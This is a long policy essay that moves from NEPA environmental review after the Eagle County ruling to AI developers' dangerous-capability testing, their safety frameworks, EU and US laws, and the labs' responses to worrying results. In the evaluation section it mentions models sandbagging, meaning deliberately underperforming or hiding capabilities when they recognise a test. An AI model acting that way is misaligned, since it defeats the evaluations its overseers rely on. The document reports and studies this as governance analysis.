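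The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that courts now owe agencies "substantial" deference when they review these documents. An agency also doesn't have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from its own, or outside its control. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that a flawed study does not always invalidate a project's approval. A court should ask whether the agency might have decided differently if it had corrected the flaw.

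That question is similar to asking about the value of information, which is zero for a decision-maker who would do the same thing anyway. But it covers only the agency's decision. In the Methow case, the justices pointed out that an impact statement also gives other public bodies notice in time to act. A county that learns about the expected harm to the deer can change its zoning even if the Forest Service has already decided.

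Lawyers disagree about how much the 2025 ruling changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcome the decision and say that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a tool for defeating projects. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* describes the ruling as a significant cut to the law, made in the name of a "course correction".

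### How the duty can change a project early

An agency can often avoid a full impact statement by making its project less harmful. Suppose a planned road would drain a wetland, which is a significant effect, and the statement would take two years. If each month of delay costs $50,000, the delay alone costs $1.2 million. Moving the road away from the wetland costs $400,000 and leaves no significant effect, so the agency moves it. If delay cost only $10,000 a month, or $240,000 in total, the agency would save money by doing the study and could then legally drain the wetland.

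In this case, the developer spares the wetland to avoid the expense of a study, and nobody has to learn anything new. Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005) conclude in *EIA screening in Denmark* that screening, which determines whether a project needs a full assessment, is in effect a form of regulation and can bring environmental benefits at reasonable cost. But developers can also avoid a study without sparing anything. For example, if a law exempts small pig farms, a farmer might split the application for one large farm into two, much like the plants that left the toxic-release register by using slightly less solvent.

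The duty can also change who works at an agency. An agency that builds dams needs engineers, but once it has to study how dams affect fish, it also needs fisheries scientists. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) argues that these specialists probably care about fish and will speak up for them in internal discussions, and mentions research that found this at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995) say that assessment can also influence senior officials' attitudes and an organisation's standard procedures. If so, it may improve even projects that are never assessed, in which case comparing assessed and unassessed projects would understate its benefit. The nausea trial may have understated the benefit of risk scores in the same way, if anaesthetists learned from colleagues who saw them.

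Finally, an impact statement gives opponents facts and grounds for a lawsuit. Opponents of the Methow resort could quote the 50% estimate from the Forest Service's own document. An agency that expects a lawsuit may drop the worst part of a plan in advance, or it may just write a more thorough statement. *Seven County* weakens this incentive but doesn't affect the specialists an agency has already hired.

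### How often projects changed

The early American evidence is mixed. According to a history by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, by March 1976 the Corps had dropped more than a dozen proposed projects because its NEPA reviews, "not litigation", revealed significant environmental damage. It had paused eleven others until it could finish the analysis. The Corps had an obvious interest in looking responsive, and the count doesn't show what share of its projects it dropped. Hill and Ortolano concluded in 1978 that the duty to consider alternatives had made only a cosmetic difference to water projects by the Corps and the Soil Conservation Service.

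European researchers have studied more cases systematically. In Britain, developers of certain large projects have had to submit an environmental statement with their planning application since 1988, and the local planning authority then decides on the application. Wood and Jones (1997), in *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, studied 40 cases using documents and interviews with the people involved. They found a "gradual rather than a revolutionary effect". Cashmore, in *Evaluating effectiveness of EIA*, presents their figures for influence on decisions alongside those from a 2002 study by Gwilliam.

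| Influence of the assessment on the decision | Wood and Jones | Gwilliam |
|---|---|---|
| Large, substantial or considerable | 35% | 28% |
| Medium, moderate or some | 26% | 46% |
| Small or marginal | 29% | 24% |
| None | 5% | 2% |
| No comment | 5% | – |

These are judgements, and people who have spent months on an assessment may overrate its influence. *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process*, a related review of 40 British cases by Jones, Wood and Dipper, found mixed performance, although the "overwhelming response" was that assessment had been beneficial.

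Changes to the projects themselves are firmer evidence. In Wood and Jones's cases, developers modified 31% of projects only before the statement came out, 16% only afterwards and 21% at both stages, and left 32% unchanged. So about half of the projects changed before the public could read the statement.

A Danish evaluation of 36 cases found even more changes. Developers modified about half of the projects before they formally applied and more than 90% during the formal process, though most of these changes were minor. Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen, in *Mission Impossible*, counted 725 times that someone raised an issue about these projects, more than 80% of them in the two public hearings. The issues included landscape, wildlife, noise and transport. But when the authorities set requirements, they mostly narrowed the list to problems that environmental law already covered, such as smoke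 and waste, so some of the requirements would probably have applied without any assessment.

A good assessment can also propose protective measures that never become binding. *Impact mitigation in environmental impact assessment* (Tinker, Cobb and colleagues, 2005) examined 40 approved applications in the east of England and found that planning authorities had turned only half of the proposed measures into enforceable conditions or agreements. Some of the others may have been too vague to enforce. The authorities also imposed many conditions that did not come directly from the environmental statements, perhaps because other people had raised the problems. The study compared documents, so it doesn't show which measures developers carried out.

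Even a useful assessment can go out of date. Nordregio, a Nordic research institute, examined five large projects and found that assessment had limited influence on three; the other two projects never started. At the Hallandsås railway tunnel in Sweden, the builders changed important technical and chemical methods during construction, which made the earlier analysis obsolete.

Cashmore and colleagues concluded in a 2004 review that assessments played a limited role in approval and design decisions, mainly because they passively supplied information to a separate decision process. They suspected that the assessments' indirect benefits were larger than most people assumed, but called the overall contribution to sustainable development largely unknown.

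None of these studies can show what would have happened to the same project without an assessment. A developer who moves a site entrance after a public hearing might have moved it anyway because of ordinary planning rules. The British and Danish cases also involve authorities that can impose conditions, so those cases are weak evidence about what happens when an agency assesses its own project and is free to ignore the result.

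### Longer documents and uncounted changes

Critics say that NEPA has produced longer documents without better decisions. The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Effectiveness Study* recorded complaints that the process took too long and the analyses were too detailed. Agencies have reason to write too much, since judges are more likely to fault them for omissions than for unnecessary chapters. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the *Seven County* opinion, urged agencies to stop producing such long statements. Congress had already set a limit of 150 pages in 2023, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, but the limit excludes appendices.

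The duty to write an environmental impact statement may be useful even when the statement is long, expensive and of little help to the decision-maker, because many of the duty's effects may come before the final document. Suppose agencies consider 100 projects. They drop 15 after a preliminary look at the environmental effects, redesign 25 before publishing anything, and change another 6 during the formal review. A researcher who studies only the formal reviews would count 6 changes in 85 projects, or 7%, although the agencies changed or dropped 46 of the original 100.

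Early changes are also the easiest to credit to the wrong cause. If ordinary budgeting and engineering would have led agencies to drop or redesign 30 of those 46 projects anyway, the duty affected only 16. That is still more than one would infer from the formal reviews, but only about a third of the 46 that a defender of NEPA might claim. An agency's own list of projects it improved can't show how many of the improvements were due to the law, because it doesn't show what the agency would have done otherwise.

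### Information, delay and lawsuits

Even if NEPA did stop a project, the reason may have been unrelated to what the study found. Suppose 20 of the 100 projects would do serious damage. If agencies learn which ones and drop half of them, they abandon 10 damaging projects and no others. If they learn nothing, but delays lead them to abandon one project in ten regardless of merit, they also abandon 10, of which about 8 would not have done serious damage. Counting abandoned projects would not distinguish the two cases.

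Sources disagree about how much delay and litigation NEPA causes. *Debunking the Myths Behind the NEPA Review Process* argues that the data do not support claims of undue delay and excessive litigation. An opinion piece in Westword criticizes Kavanaugh for not giving specific support for each of his charges against the law. Only a tiny fraction of environmental reviews end in court, but lawsuits are common among large projects. In a sample of 355 major transport and energy projects that completed a federal study between 2010 and 2018, opponents sued before construction over 28% of those that needed a full impact statement. Of those cases, 89% included a NEPA claim.

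Solar energy projects had the highest lawsuit rate, at nearly two thirds. Some solar farms damage valuable desert habitat, so these lawsuits aren't necessarily misguided. Still, a process that most often delays clean power does not reliably target the projects that do the most environmental harm overall.

*Evaluation of Public Participation* (2023), a German report, finds a clear environmental benefit when citizens and environmental groups take part in project approvals. They bring both local knowledge and political pressure, and either may improve a project.

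The Methow resort shows how easily one could credit the wrong cause for an outcome. Nobody ever built the resort, even though its opponents lost in the Supreme Court almost five years after the Forest Service approved the permit. The years in court, money or the market for skiing may have contributed. The impact statement's findings are a less likely explanation, since the statement recommended going ahead.

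The *Seven County* ruling could help researchers separate these effects. If agencies now change far fewer projects, the threat of lawsuits probably caused many of the earlier changes. If agencies keep changing projects at the same rate, the studies and the specialists who write them probably matter more than critics think. Researchers would have to examine plans from before the formal review and account for any other changes in federal policy since May 2025.

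## What a worrying test result obliges an AI developer to do

The Forest Service had to study the ski resort's effects on mule deer, but could then approve the resort anyway. Most AI developers are in a similar position. Laws in Europe and California require the largest developers to assess their models for severe risks and publish some information about how they do so. A developer's response to a bad result depends largely on a policy that it wrote and can change.

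### How testers look for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons development. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use substitute tasks. They begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and which steps that person would need help with. For a cyberattack, one step is to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. To test this step, they collect programs with known flaws, give the model tools and count how often it succeeds. For biological weapons, they may ask the model questions that specialists find hard, or run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model.

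A model's test score depends on how hard the testers try to get a good performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

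Getting a model to perform a task proves that it has the capability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failing to do so proves only that these testers did not elicit the capability with the tools they had. Barnett and Thiergart describe test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and argue that no amount of extra testing turns them into an upper bound.

Even with perfect tools, a short test can miss a rare success. Suppose a model completes an attack once in every 200 attempts. Testers who try 50 times have a 78% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who tries 1,000 times has a more than 99% chance of at least one.

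Testers have some advantages over criminals. They can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it would be decent evidence against misuse if testers tried harder than any plausible attacker and still failed, though they doubt current tests meet this standard. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

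The problem is worse if the worry is that the model itself might act against its developer. It might use abilities that no human tester has drawn out, or recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists hidden capabilities and undetected awareness of being tested among the limitations of its assessment.

Developers also keep improving their models between tests. They allow for this by looking for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but the abilities are not guaranteed to appear in that order. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it could not make confident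 predictions with its techniques. In some tests it had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

A positive result can be hard to interpret too. The question for biological weapons is whether a model would significantly help someone make one, and a good score on exam questions doesn't settle that. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post explaining its new policy, the company's models pass most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and developers have released stronger models by the time the results of such trials arrive. It therefore matters a lot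 who judges whether the model has passed the threshold.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer is meant to strengthen its safeguards or halt.

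The earlier form of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to a self-imposed requirement to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model was about to pass a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. But Williams and Freund point to a footnote, broadened in the policy's second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

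Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July, keeps this structure. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 or use better ones. Those safeguards include AI filters that block dangerous content, vetting of users who need exemptions, and protection against theft of the weights.

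Reaching the threshold for automated AI research has weaker consequences, although Anthropic thinks this capability could lead to all the other dangers. It recommends that all developers who reach the threshold make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, examine its models' behaviour, improve how it tries to break its own safeguards, and publish reports on the risks.

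Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and this delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show it has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Recognizing these situations requires knowledge of rivals' unreleased models and internal security, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. The policy also allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances but does not require it to.

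Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already just as risky. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and breaking it carries no fine. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

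### A threshold that moved

What a test result obliges a developer to do depends heavily on how the threshold is defined, as Anthropic's research threshold shows. Until February 2026, the next threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not reached the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a more demanding one.

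The new threshold concerns the speed of AI progress. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a 9-fold gain. Progress has doubled when one year brings the gain of two normal years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not be enough. In July the company specified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because overall progress would then be steady.

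Each change has sensible reasons, and the last one fits the worry about runaway acceleration. But the company that has to meet the threshold redefined it while its models were approaching it.

Outside researchers soon disagreed with Anthropic about whether it had already crossed the new threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months examining the company's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The trigger is a doubling, which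 falls within that range, so deciding whether it has been met requires judgment.

On 10 November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended share prospectus in which the company announced this. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on anything observed in current ones. Documentation for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, says that this model has probably not met the threshold.

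Under version 3.4, this determination does not by itself require Anthropic to slow down. An outside review is required when a risk report omits important information and covers a model that has passed the threshold. Anthropic doesn't think any single released model has passed it, so it's not clear that even this duty applies yet.

METR had already reviewed the August report without being required to, but the public can check little of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be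 commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems may be dangerous even before deployment.

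On paper this is a required action, and a stronger one than most of Anthropic's current commitments, but its strength in practice depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 version, complains that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework covers only dangers OpenAI has named in advance and can measure.

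The standard of proof that triggers an obligation matters just as much. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached the Critical level. A rule that applies when a developer can't rule out a danger takes effect earlier than one that requires proof, but it also raises more false alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described the evidence as preliminary and tied it to stronger safeguards throughout training.

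OpenAI can also loosen the framework. Fortune (2025) reports that before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The new version allows the release of high-risk models with suitable precautions, and lets the company consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one. It also moved the risk of mass persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's ordinary rules for users.

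Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind sets the levels, judges the argument and revises the framework. Like Anthropic, it treats some of its strongest security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

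### What the laws add

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. It leaves the details to a code of practice. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must define in advance which risks they would accept. If a model's risks are unacceptable by that definition, they may not go ahead with developing or selling it until they have reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

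This is the closest any of these laws comes to a binding trigger. Developers write their own criteria, so they can set a lenient trigger, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

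California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The law makes a developer's own promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the threshold. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

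A developer can reduce even this exposure by promising less in the document the law applies to. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls the compliance framework weaker and objects that it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. New York's employers could likewise decide how much of the hiring law applied to them by how they described their software. A California developer can rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

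New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law drops the ban and instead follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

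The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the Accord also encourages something like embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

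| Rule | Trigger | What must follow | Who decides it is met | Who can change it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons | Model could significantly help make them | Existing safeguards or better | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Reputation |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | AI replaces its researchers or doubles progress | Reports, monitoring and security research; delay in two situations | Same | Board | Reputation |
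| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Sufficient safeguards before release (High) or during development too (Critical) | Leadership, with internal advice | OpenAI | Reputation |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Adequate safety case before general release | Internal governance body | Google DeepMind | Reputation |
| EU AI Act and code | Risk unacceptable by the developer's own criteria | Reduce the risk or hold back | Developer, then the Commission | EU legislators; the Commission for the code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal |
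| California SB 53 | Set by the developer's framework | Whatever the framework promises | Developer | Legislature; developer for its framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Set by the developer's framework | Whatever the framework promises | Developer | Legislature; developer for its framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | No set test result reported | Internal controls and outside audit | Signatories | Signatories | None in law |

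### Why commit in advance

Developers can write a sensible rule more easily before they know what they would lose by following it. Once a company has spent heavily on a model, and customers and investors are waiting, the people who judge an ambiguous test result also have the most to lose from a bad one. METR examined Anthropic's data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A firm rule also protects employees who want to delay a release. A safety researcher who can point to a policy that forbids the release is in a stronger position than one who only has a bad feeling about it, much as Kentucky's judges could point to the legislature when they released someone.

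Anthropic's experience is some evidence for this. It credits its old policy with forcing it to make safeguards a condition of launching models, and says its filters against biological misuse became more accurate as a result. This is a company's account of its own policy, with no comparison group. Other developers installed similar filters, which could mean the policy spread or that they would have built them anyway.

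Williams and Freund add that a pause would communicate something that no report can. When a company gives up revenue because of a test result, it shows governments and rivals that it takes the result seriously. If it instead published a report describing the risk as unacceptably high and defending the release, the report would probably get less attention.

The new policy relies instead on public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, and these have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological filters, almost three months before the deadline. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence when it set that goal. An earlier goal, completed in April, was less demanding, since it was only to launch some security projects. Goals like these can speed up useful work, but none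 of them stops a model if the work is late.

### Why a strict trigger can backfire

A threshold that is easy to check tends to be crude. Anyone can check whether a model scores above 80% on a biology exam, but a model may reach that score without being able to help anyone make a weapon. A threshold closer to the real danger takes judgement to apply, which brings back the discretion that the rule was meant to remove. Anthropic gives this ambiguity as one of its main reasons for rewriting the policy. It had expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its case was weak when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one.

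A strict rule also gives developers a reason to test badly. In the earlier example of the hazardous product, the rule to hold back after a positive result cut the total expected loss from 4 to 1.65. Now suppose the company runs the tests itself and puts in less effort, so that they catch 30% of hazards instead of 80% and give 4% false alarms instead of 10%. A positive result then comes up with probability 0.03 + 0.036 = 0.066, and the total loss is

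0.066 × 5 + 0.07 × 40 = 0.33 + 2.80 = 3.13

The rule has lost almost two thirds of its benefit, even though the company has followed it exactly. The company bears only a tenth of the harm, and its own expected loss falls from 0.93 to 0.61.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made a version of this argument about itself. Its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive is stronger when the required response is more burdensome. In 2025 Anthropic applied its biological safeguards even though it wasn't sure that its model had passed the threshold, and it describes the cost as reasonable. It would be much harder for the company to be honest about a threshold if doing so meant a pause of unknown length.

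One remedy is to let someone else run the tests, or at least decide whether they were strong enough. Anthropic's policy requires that external reviewers have no financial interest in the company and be likely to speak frankly. But they comment on the chief executive's decision, and can't themselves declare that a threshold has been crossed.

### Careful developers and their rivals

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't control the risk from a whole industry. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It adds that a company may be unable to achieve some safeguards on its own. RAND, a policy research institute, has said that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from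 national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

The argument about rivals is plausible, but the fact that they won't stop isn't enough to establish it. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3% chance, independently of each other. If both go ahead, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. If the careful developer pauses, the risk is 3%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk from 3% to more than 4.9%. That could happen if the rival no longer feels pressure to match the careful developer's safeguards, or if safety research suffers badly. But this depends on how competitors would behave, which a company that profits from continuing is poorly placed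 to judge.

Critics have also pointed out that the old policy already dealt with reckless rivals through its escape clause. Williams and Freund reply that using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

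If competition prevents a single company from binding itself, the obvious answer is a law that binds all of them. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic lobbied for one less strongly than its own reasoning called for. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation with five elements, including compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

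A federal law could leave developers with fewer enforceable duties after a worrying test result than California imposes today, if it overrode state laws and set a very high bar for blocking a dangerous model. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model, and thezvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now opposes broadly overriding state laws.

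## What AI developers did after worrying test results

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and its policy allowed it to continue. But in 2025 and 2026 developers sometimes did more than their policies clearly required. They added safeguards, withheld some features from the public and, in one case, shelved a model due out within weeks. It is harder to establish whether the test results led them to do so.

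### Uncertain results on biological weapons

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether it could help people make biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post, cites a TIME article reporting that evaluators thought the model might be able to help novices. Anthropic itself announced that it had not yet determined whether the model needed stronger safeguards but was introducing them anyway.

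Anthropic's safeguards included AI filters that screen conversations in real time and payments to outsiders who find ways past them. They were meant to block sustained help with a weapons project rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives staff a chance to notice.

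Anthropic called its decision to apply stronger safeguards proactive and said its policy allowed them even when it wasn't sure they were needed. But Anthropic also described the policy as requiring stronger safeguards for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. On that reading, uncertainty alone was enough to require the safeguards, and Anthropic had less choice than its announcement suggests.

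Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on the safeguards when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them, because it expected that a model soon would. The test result therefore did not cause Anthropic to build the safeguards, but it may have determined which model got them. On the day it launched Opus 4, Anthropic also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with only its ordinary safeguards. The stronger ones were ready by then, so some difference between the models must explain why only Opus 4 got them. That difference could be the biology test results, or simply that Opus 4 was more capable.

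OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI's framework required the safeguards once the model had that label, but OpenAI chose to apply the label despite the uncertainty. OpenAI later said it had already set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold.

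By late 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. This is sensible if tests can miss dangerous abilities, but a company that prepares safeguards for every model will build them with or without a worrying result. Test results then change its safeguards only if a clean result leads the company to remove them or an even worse result leads it to add more.

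### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. According to Amodei's account, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models until June, and Anthropic released them generally once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei has described Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted version, as emblematic of the discovery that the most advanced models pose very real risks to cybersecurity and could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure.

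Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required the limited launch, since its thresholds concerned weapons and automated research rather than hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He wrote this while defending his company against a critic, and a limited launch can suit a company for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Still, four months is a long time to keep a leading product from most customers.

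The restriction gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. But by October, Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on evaluations from the previous few days, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

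OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that in further tests Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for writing attacks on known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

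In this case, OpenAI's policy clearly required action. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, trained the model to refuse more requests, and initially limited its advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. But it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient, 25 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. Outsiders never learned how close the decision was.

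In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, such as separate filters and account monitoring, so the refusal rate alone gives little indication of how many attacks the safeguards would stop.

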